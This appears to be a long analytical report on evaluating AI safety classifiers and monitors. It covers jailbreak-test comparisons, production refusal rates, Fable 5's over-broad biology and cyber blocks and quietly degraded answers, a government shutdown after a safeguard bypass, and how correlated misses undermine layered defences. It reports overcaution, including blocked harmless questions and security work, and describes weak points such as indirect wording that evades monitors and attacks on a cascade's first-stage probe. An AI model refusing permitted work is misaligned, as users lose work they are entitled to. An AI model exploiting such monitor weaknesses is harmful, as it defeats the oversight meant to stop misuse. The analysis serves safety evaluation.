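The four tests differ in almost every choice that affects a result.

| | What counts as a failure | Attacker | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | One jailbreak that works on 75% of the requests in a subject | A program or an expert, with fixed attacks | Weapons, explosives and cyber |
| Gray Swan | One successful attempt | Attacks from paid contests | Chemical and biological weapons |
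| Artificial Analysis | A harmful request answered or a harmless one refused | Plain requests and common techniques | Widely condemned harms |
| GAO | One workable plan | People who adapt for up to 24 hours | A bomb and the electrical grid |

These differences explain why GAO could succeed against all four chatbots while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT. GAO's investigators needed one plan and could change their approach whenever a chatbot refused. A jailbreak in FAR.AI's test had to work unchanged on at least 54 requests. The models may have differed too, since GAO tested in the spring and FAR.AI in late June and July.

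How models rank can change with the attacker's effort. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares 15 models under single messages and under longer conversations in which the attack continues. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar attack success rates on single messages (2.2% and 2.7%), but their rates in longer conversations were 11% and 25%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 percentage points, while the rates for all three of Amazon's Nova models fell. Turning on one Grok model's reasoning mode lowered its rate in conversations by 45 percentage points, so two honest testers could report very different results for the same product. Cisco sells security products, which gives it an interest in showing that models need more protection.

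The BioTIER and FAR.AI tests put Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in opposite orders for a different reason. In the BioTIER test of 2 July, Gemini refused more of the risky prompts than GPT-5.5 did. FAR.AI tested both models in the same week and found many universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.5, but all of Gemini's failures in FAR.AI's random search were outside biology. That search found no failures in biology for either model, so it gave no biology ranking to compare with BioTIER's.

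The two tests also use different kinds of questions. BioTIER's direct questions include some about research with legitimate uses. FAR.AI tried to exclude such questions and disguised the ones it used with jailbreaks. GPT-5.5 may therefore have had a more permissive policy than Gemini but firmer enforcement.

Testers also disagree about how serious a successful jailbreak is. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak whether or not its answers are accurate, and GAO counts a plan even though the underlying information was already available. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common severity scale in November 2026, with criteria similar to those in Anthropic's draft. Testers who adopted it could agree on how serious their findings were, but they would still have to report how much effort they had put into searching.

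## Records from deployed systems

A deployed classifier receives whatever real users send, in the proportions they send it. The developer can measure how many requests it flags, how much computing power the screening uses, and how many users complain or appeal. None of these measurements includes misses, because a harmful exchange that gets past the classifier looks like ordinary traffic in the logs.

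Complaints are also one-sided, because a biologist whose question is blocked has a reason to write to the developer, while an attacker who got an answer does not. Day-to-day pressure on a developer therefore comes almost entirely from false alarms, until an outsider reports a bypass.

### A month of shadow deployment

In a *shadow deployment*, a developer runs a classifier on real traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. The classifier's mistakes therefore don't affect users, but the developer also can't learn from user complaints or see how attackers respond to being blocked.

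Cunningham and colleagues tested their newest system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or 500 in a million. They call this substantially lower than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. Their own results for three other systems allow different comparisons:

| System | Production traffic refused | Newest system's rate compared with this | Compute (separate classifiers = 100) |
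|---|---|---|---|
| System in the 2025 study | 0.38% | 87% lower | not on this scale |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 32% lower | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 32% higher | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 0.036% | 39% higher | 27.8 |
| Cascade with an activation probe (newest) | 0.050% | | 3.5 |

The newest system refuses queries far less often than the system in the 2025 study, but it refuses about 140 more per million than the cascade that came just before it. Its clear advantage over that cascade is that it needs only about an eighth of the computing power.

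Most of the fall from 0.38% also seems to have little to do with the new designs. The system with separate input and output classifiers follows the 2025 design, yet it refused only 0.073% of traffic, a drop that accounts for 93% of the fall. A stricter limit on false alarms may be the main reason. Cunningham and colleagues set this system's thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, whereas Sharma and colleagues had allowed up to half a percentage point of added false positives on the same collection. The comparison is rough because the 2025 system covered only chemical weapons and the two studies measured different traffic.

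These percentages are refusal rates, which include correct refusals as well as false alarms. If ten queries in a million are harmful, at least 490 of the newest system's 500 refusals per million are false alarms. If 200 are harmful and the system catches them all, 300 refusals are false alarms, and the false-positive rate is 0.03%. The 140 extra refusals could likewise all be mistakes, or some could be harmful requests that the earlier cascade would have missed. The red-team counts for the two systems are too small to show which.

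A developer's reported flag rate also depends on which stage of a cascade it counts. The newest system's probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, or about 110 escalations for every refusal. A developer that published the probe's flag rate would appear to block one query in 18, although the system answered almost all of those queries.

An average refusal rate over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused most often. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and the separate classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat, but the probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A new classifier could therefore refuse more of scientists' harmless requests even if the overall rate stayed the same.

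### Fallbacks on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. The figure is up to a hundred times the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, but the two rates are measured in different units.

A session can contain many requests, and it counts as flagged if any one of them is flagged. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, which is Sonnet's rate, a session of 100 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. If Fable's sessions were that long, its classifiers might be no stricter than Sonnet's. If sessions averaged 20 requests, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, roughly five times the Sonnet rate. Flags probably cluster, because someone who asks one question about viruses tends to ask several,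 so the true rate per request is probably higher than this calculation gives.

Fable's classifiers also cover much more than the Sonnet system, which screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They cover cyberattacks, most of biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. The flag rate would therefore have risen even if the two systems were equally accurate.

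Anthropic later acknowledged that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable, because it considered the potential harm from misuse catastrophic. A student's harmless question about cell division could set off the classifier even when it was working as intended. The 5% therefore includes both mistakes and deliberate blocks, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier separates dangerous biology queries from harmless ones.

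### The safety margin in practice

For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), writing exploits | Block for now |
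| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and the edge of the benign one. Anthropic says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin also helps against jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the classifier's boundary may reach only the harmless material inside the margin.

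Blocks on legitimate work in the high-risk category don't count as false positives, and neither do blocks on a virologist's dual-use questions. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work in this category differ mainly in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have, and a classifier can't verify either from the text.

### What users objected to

Some early blocks were hard to defend under any policy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch and was switched to the older model. Fable soon answered the same question normally. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable refused even to read blog posts loosely related to security. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said that the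 words "write secure code" set off the safeguards, although Anthropic lists secure coding as benign.

These reports show that such mistakes happened, but not how often, because people post the most absurd blocks and rarely mention the requests that went through. A developer could use its logs to check whether a complaint was typical. Outsiders can't, because they have only the complaints and the 5% figure.

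Anthropic's safeguards against the use of Fable to build rival AI models drew a different objection, which was that they were invisible at launch. Instead of switching to another model, the system would make Fable's answers worse without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. If they sent 1%, about 3% would be.

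In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, though he found them frustrating. He objected to making a model less capable without telling the user, and asked why AI research didn't get an ordinary classifier too. Hidden safeguards also make errors harder to record, because a researcher who receives a poor answer can't tell whether a safeguard was triggered by mistake or the model is weak, and so has nothing specific to report.

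Anthropic made these interventions visible a day after the launch, following a backlash. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In its announcement, copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be stricter to remain robust because they are easier to work around. It also told users that they could report mistaken flags through feedback buttons in its apps or an appeal form for programmers.

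Appeals can help a developer find false alarms, but the number of appeals is a poor estimate of the number of mistakes. Instead of appealing, many users will rephrase the question or accept the older model's answer, and some will leave. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for security problems in his own product. The tool found one, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption, he would have had to wait several business days, show identity documents and give up privacy terms on data retention. He switched to an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, which confirmed the problem and fixed it.

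He argues that criminals can make the same switch, so the safeguards mostly burden honest people. His argument is strong where the open model is good enough for the task, as it was for his. It is weaker for attacks that only the most capable models can carry out, which Anthropic says it most wants to prevent. Anthropic's logs would record one block, but not that it led him to move his security work elsewhere.

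### Fallback or delay

Anthropic's main defence of launching Fable with a broad biology classifier is that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. The improved classifier arrived on 7 August, 59 days after the launch, which fits that estimate. Programmers who never ask about biology got the model about two months earlier, with almost no drawback from the broad classifier.

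The argument applies less fully to biologists, who had to wait either way. It also omits the option of launching on time with a narrower classifier and accepting that it would miss more dangerous requests. Whether that would have been reckless depends on how many dangerous requests the extra blocks stopped, which can't be determined from the flag rate.

A fallback does less damage than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of the damage that remains. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos completed 60.9% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and Fable completed 55.8%. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they prevented Fable from completing about one in 12 of the tasks it could otherwise do, but some of the gap may be due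 to chance. On two other benchmarks, Fable 5 scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened, so automated work can still fail when there is a fallback.

### Fewer interventions in later versions

In August, Anthropic said that new biology safeguards had cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a flagged request goes to an Opus model instead of Fable, by about 85% in its testing. It had consulted experts, rewritten the classifier's rules to describe exempt harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could then help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus.

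When Fable 5.1 followed in September, Anthropic described the 85% as a reduction in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which is narrower than a reduction in all biology fallbacks. The classifier still blocks researchers' questions by design, so if those questions make up a large share of biology traffic, the two reductions could differ considerably.

The cybersecurity figures have a similar problem. Anthropic says in one place that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and in another that Claude Code users will see around 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives. Part of the reduction also comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Dropping a rule reduces the number of flagged requests without making the classifier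 any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Anthropic increasingly relies on verifying users to help professionals whose work is still blocked. Vetted cybersecurity specialists and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in their field. Anthropic had expanded both verification programmes by the time it released Fable 5.2 in November, while keeping strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Verification provides information that a classifier can't get from the text. It also shifts some of the burden of false alarms from blocked answers to paperwork and waiting, which flag rates don't measure.

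### Searching the traffic for misses

To find harmful conversations that a classifier missed, a developer needs a second method of detection and permission to keep the conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method at Anthropic. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation for harm. Its assessment includes the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

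On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier rather than strict recall, because they leave out harmful conversations that both systems missed. A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for automatic blocking, since it would produce 100,000 false flags in 10 million harmless conversations. It is more tolerable when the flags only help reviewers decide what to read first.

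The most informative result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who say that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is direct evidence that misses occur in deployment and that some are large. The result doesn't include a miss rate, and the method covers violations of Anthropic's general usage policy, so the misuse may not have involved weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

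Such searches require stored data. Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even for business customers, partly to find attacks spread across many requests and to identify false positives. Customers objected, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic announced a system in which businesses keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention. This protects confidential work but leaves Anthropic less traffic to search for misses afterward.

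### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from unnamed sources on the different sides. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

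On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

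That day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It argued that recalling models for such findings would stop nearly all releases across the industry, because every safeguard in use has similar weaknesses.

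The government has said much less in public. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, and David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the issue serious but easy to resolve. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things, unless officials believed that the bypass unlocked more capabilities than Amazon had demonstrated.

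The government may have had other information. Fortune (2026) relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. If true, that would be a far more serious failure than a researcher's demonstration, but nobody has confirmed it publicly. Politics may also have influenced the response. The Decoder cites a source who said officials were bothered by a "lack of seriousness" in Anthropic's handling of the release, and Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The severity of the government's response is therefore a poor measure of how serious the bypass was.

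An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative or because the government had asked for feedback. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to what the report contained. She thought Fable had given the kind of help that defenders need from any AI model.

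Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

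In Anthropic's tests, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the code Fable wrote to demonstrate an exploit. If these tests are right, an attacker gained almost nothing from the bypass.

Anthropic describes the exposed behaviour as routine defensive work inside the safety margin, but its own list places exploit development in the high-risk category, which the classifiers are supposed to block. The exploit demonstration may have been harmless because the vulnerability was easy, but that doesn't show that the classifier worked, since it should still have blocked this kind of output. Such a failure is trivial on any severity scale that compares a jailbreak with existing tools, but it is a miss when measuring recall.

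Anthropic says the retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign, but the company gave no percentage for the increase. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate when it imposed export controls.

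The shutdown lasted about 18 days and affected every Fable user. If traffic is steady and 5% of sessions trigger a fallback, it would take about 360 days for fallbacks to affect as many sessions. Because one publicised miss, even a minor one, can cause that much disruption, the developer has a strong reason to keep its safety margin wide.

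## How the errors of several layers combine

A harmful request to a model such as Fable 5 succeeds only if the main model answers it and no classifier stops the answer. Suppose the main model answers 5% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 5%. If these failures are independent, both occur for 0.25% of the requests (0.05 × 0.05). This is the usual argument for *layered defence*, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

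The result is too low if the layers tend to fail on the same requests. For two layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of harmful requests that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the misses, counting each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. If both layers miss 5%, the results are:

| Correlation | Both layers miss | Second layer's miss rate on requests that the first missed |
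|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.3 sounds modest, but it makes the joint miss rate nearly seven times as high.

Two layers' misses can be correlated even if the layers have no flaw in common, because some requests are hard for any safeguard to catch. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are well disguised, and each layer misses half of these and catches everything else. Each layer then misses 5% of all harmful requests. Even if the layers fail independently on the disguised requests, both miss a quarter of them, or 2.5% of all harmful requests. This is ten times the 0.25% found by multiplying the two overall miss rates, and the correlation between the layers' misses is about 0.47.

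A low correlation can also be misleading when the layers differ in strength. If one layer misses 1% of harmful requests and the other misses 20%, the correlation between their misses can't exceed about 0.2. At that value, every harmful request that gets past the better layer also gets past the weaker one, so the weaker layer catches nothing the better layer missed.

### The requests that the main model answers

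For a main model and a classifier, the joint miss rate can also be written as

share of harmful requests the main model answers × (1 − classifier's recall on those requests).

The recall in this expression can be very different from recall on all harmful requests. Suppose the main model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers 100. A classifier that misses 50 of the 1,000 has an overall recall of 95%. If its misses are spread evenly across the requests, five are among the 100 that the model answers. But if 40 are among those 100, the classifier's recall on answered requests is only 60%, and eight times as many harmful answers reach users.

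Karne (2026) measured this directly in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request was written in three versions that stated the same intent more or less openly. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT had eight chances to answer each version, and a version counted as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the most indirect.

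Karne then tested four guard models and three methods that read Gemma's activations. He set every threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless conversations. These are the results for the most indirect versions:

| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% |
| Latent Guard (activations) | 66% | 24% |
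| Attention probe (activations) | 71% | 22% |
| Linear probe (activations) | 67% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. Karne checked whether this was because indirect requests are milder, which would mean that Gemma and the monitors were right to let them through. Gemma refused 344 requests in the bluntest version but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful by the standard of the original request.

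The main model and the monitors seem to make the same mistake of treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. When Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction associated with blunter wording, without changing the text, its recall on the answered requests rose from 26% to 100%. Retraining Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness raised that recall from 24% to 89%, so the overlap in errors isn't inevitable. All seven monitors judged only the request, and an exchange classifier might do better because a harmful answer can be explicit even when the request isn't.

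The overlap in errors may also depend on when a monitor reads the model's activations. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared 38 activation monitors on 15 models with the models' own refusals, at the same false-alarm rate. The refusals caught 32% of reworded harmful prompts. One monitor that read the activations just before the answer began caught 44%, but its scores closely followed the model's decision to refuse. Monitors that were largely independent of that decision didn't clearly catch more than the refusals.

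Mishra and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 caught 19% of the harmful prompts that their software labelled as answered. This is a poor estimate of its recall on harmful answers, because the software checked only for typical refusal phrases. In an audit of 135 responses labelled as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

Recall on answered requests also has to be measured separately for each main model, because models fail on different requests. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares the responses of seven models to 6,000 prompts. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. For 43 of the 509, all three Gemma models gave harmful answers and no other model did. A classifier that misses those 43 would be a much bigger problem for a company using Gemma than for one using another model.

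### Any flag, every flag or an average

A developer with two classifiers can combine their verdicts in several ways. The simplest is to block an exchange if either classifier flags it. The alternative is a cascade, which blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. Suppose each classifier misses 5% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones:

| | Harmful missed, independent errors | Harmful missed, correlation 0.3 | Harmless blocked, independent errors | Harmless blocked, correlation 0.3 |
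|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Block if either flags | 0.25% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Block only if both flag | 9.75% | 8.3% | 0.01% | 0.31% |

Blocking an exchange when any classifier flags it reduces misses but increases false alarms. If seven classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges, and their errors are independent, the system would block 6.8% of harmless exchanges. To keep the total at 1%, the developer would have to raise every classifier's threshold, and each would then miss more harmful exchanges.

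Karne found that the extra false flags cancelled nearly all the benefit of combining monitors. The best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests described above. The best pair missed only 108, but it flagged 1.8% of harmless conversations, and the best single monitor missed 116 when allowed to flag the same share. When the combined rate of false flags had to stay at 1%, no pair that blocked whenever either monitor raised a flag beat the best single monitor, and all seven monitors together missed 184. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

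A cascade, by contrast, misses harmful content if either stage misses it. Its recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the second stage's recall on what the first passes to it, so it can never exceed the first stage's recall. Correlated misses help here, because the system misses less in total when both stages would miss the same content. Developers usually set the first stage's threshold low so that it misses little, and rely on the second stage to remove the false alarms.

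Cascades are attractive because they can cost less than running the second classifier on all traffic. The total is the first stage's cost plus the second stage's cost multiplied by the share of traffic that reaches it. In one of Anthropic's cascades, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of the cost of running the second classifier on everything.

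Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that a cascade sometimes slightly outperformed its strongest classifier alone. They think this happened because the two stages made different errors, so the weaker one screened out harmless prompts that the stronger one would have flagged. But they tested the cascade on a fixed set of prompts, and they warn that if an attacker can get the weak first stage to rate a prompt as clearly harmless, the stronger stage never checks it.

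Google DeepMind tested a cascade whose first stage can also block requests on its own. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that uses two thresholds to detect cyberattack requests. The cascade allows requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When about 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. The error rate was a weighted average that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, so the lower rate isn't direct evidence of higher recall.

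The miss rates of the two classifiers, each used alone, suggest why combining them might help:

| Test prompts | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests within very long texts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% |

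Each classifier has its own weak areas, but these rates don't show how often both miss the same prompt. Both would miss 8.8% of the automated red-teaming prompts if their misses were independent, and 20.7% if the probe missed everything that Flash did.

### Averaging the scores

A developer can average the classifiers' scores and apply a single threshold instead of combining their verdicts. Two moderately high scores can then lead to a block that neither would cause alone. But if one classifier wrongly gives a harmful exchange a very low score, it can pull the average below the threshold even when another has correctly detected the harm.

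Averaging two classifiers' scores helps less the more closely the scores agree. Suppose each classifier's scores follow one bell curve for harmless exchanges and another for harmful ones, with centres four standard deviations apart. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one classifier catches 82% of harmful exchanges. Averaging two raises that to 99.5% if their scores are uncorrelated within each group, 94% if the correlation is 0.5, and only 84% if it is 0.9.

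Anthropic's newest published system combines a cascade with an average. Cunningham and colleagues describe how it works on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. A linear probe reads the main model's activations while the model writes and updates its score with every token.
2. If the score passes a low threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens for about 5.5% of traffic.
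3. The system calculates a final score, 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The scores in step 3 are *logits*, which have no upper or lower limit. A probability of 50% corresponds to a logit of 0, 90% to about 2.2, and 10% to about −2.2. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a 60% probability of being harmful. The weighted score then corresponds to 77% if the classifier gives the exchange 90%, and to 32% if the classifier gives it 10%.

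The researchers smooth the probe's score so that one alarming word doesn't trigger the next stage. Training used a 16-token average, but the system in use keeps a running average that moves part of the way towards the latest score with each new token, so it has to store only one number. Too much smoothing also hurt performance, presumably because it can dilute the high scores from a short harmful passage.

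The probe determines which exchanges the classifier examines, and its score still makes up more than half of the final score for those exchanges. An attack that works well against the probe therefore weakens the second stage too. Suppose an attack lowers the probe's estimate of harm to 20%, still just high enough for escalation, and the system blocks above 50%. The classifier would then have to estimate the probability of harm at 84% or more for the system to block the exchange.

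### The experiment on 7,000 attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether a probe adds something that a second ordinary classifier doesn't. They used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, none of them from testers whose attacks had appeared in the classifiers' training data. They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a classifier made from Haiku 4.5, and another classifier about a third of that size. They set the thresholds so that each classifier and each combination flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

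About 1.4% of the recorded attacks bypassed the probe when it was used alone. This rate was lower than the smaller classifier's and close to the Haiku classifier's. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier gave the lowest bypass rate of all, well below either one's alone. Averaging the two ordinary classifiers lowered the rate only modestly.

The researchers then ranked the exchanges by each classifier's score. The Haiku classifier's ranking was less similar to the probe's than to the smaller classifier's. The researchers conclude that the Haiku classifier's errors are more independent of the probe's than of the smaller classifier's, and that this is why combining the Haiku classifier with the probe works so well.

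That explanation is plausible, but the correlation between two classifiers' scores doesn't show how many attacks both miss. They could rank thousands of easily caught attacks in different orders and still miss the same hundred. They could also agree on almost the whole ranking and differ only near the threshold, where the misses begin. The study doesn't report how many attacks both classifiers missed, which would be more direct evidence.

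The probe was also stronger than the small classifier, which might explain why it worked better alongside the Haiku classifier, even if both shared equally many errors with it.

The researchers also chose each pair's weights to minimise the bypass rate on the same 7,000 exchanges. Since they could give one classifier all the weight, a tuned pair could hardly do worse on this test than its better member. But the tuning probably explains little of the result, because equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, and the weights for the pair of ordinary classifiers were tuned too. A more serious limitation is that the attacks were recorded, so attackers couldn't adapt to the combination. In later live red teaming of a similar system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability.

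### Counting shared misses

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did count joint misses, though for safeguards that check the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 harmful actions and five safeguards. Four were "judges", general-purpose language models that decide whether to allow an action. The fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text.

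| Pair | Separate miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

By the formula at the start of this section, the correlation between the two judges' misses is about 0.43. Yang also expresses the overlap as a number of equivalent independent layers:

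n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

The two judges were equivalent to ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, independent layers, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. Using judges from different companies helped little. A judge from DeepSeek shared about as many misses with the other judges as the Claude models did with each other.

The rules and the judges seem to fail for different reasons, but Yang doesn't claim that their errors are independent. With only seven joint misses, the true rate of joint misses could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. On a separate collection of risky code, where every safeguard missed most of the cases, the errors of the rules and judges overlapped considerably more. An attacker who knows the fixed rules could also avoid them easily, and nobody in this study was trying to do so.

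A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to its value. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by 20%, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A developer could truthfully report an improvement in that layer, although the system as a whole would be no safer.

### Testing the whole stack

Knowing exactly how each layer performs alone may not be enough to predict how they perform together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that the joint-miss formula applies only when both layers receive the same input. If testers attack each layer separately, they will probably find a different successful prompt for each. Both layers then count as having failed on the same harmful request, even if neither prompt gets past both. Layers can also interact, because a layer that alters the prompt changes the next layer's input.

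Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a system with seven defensive layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, both with and without the strongest layer. The layers included a guard model, two probes, two text filters and an added safety instruction. An automated attacker that knew the defences tried 100 harmful requests in each of three runs. It succeeded on 74% of them when the model had no added layers.

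| | Predicted from separate tests | Measured on the assembled system | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers, harmful requests that succeeded | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six layers without the guard model, harmful requests that succeeded | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven layers, harmless requests refused | 60% | 83% | |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. Adding six more layers made no detectable difference to the attacker's success, but the full system refused 83% of the harmless requests, compared with 26% for the guard model alone. It even refused 23 of the 100 harmless requests that no single layer had refused.

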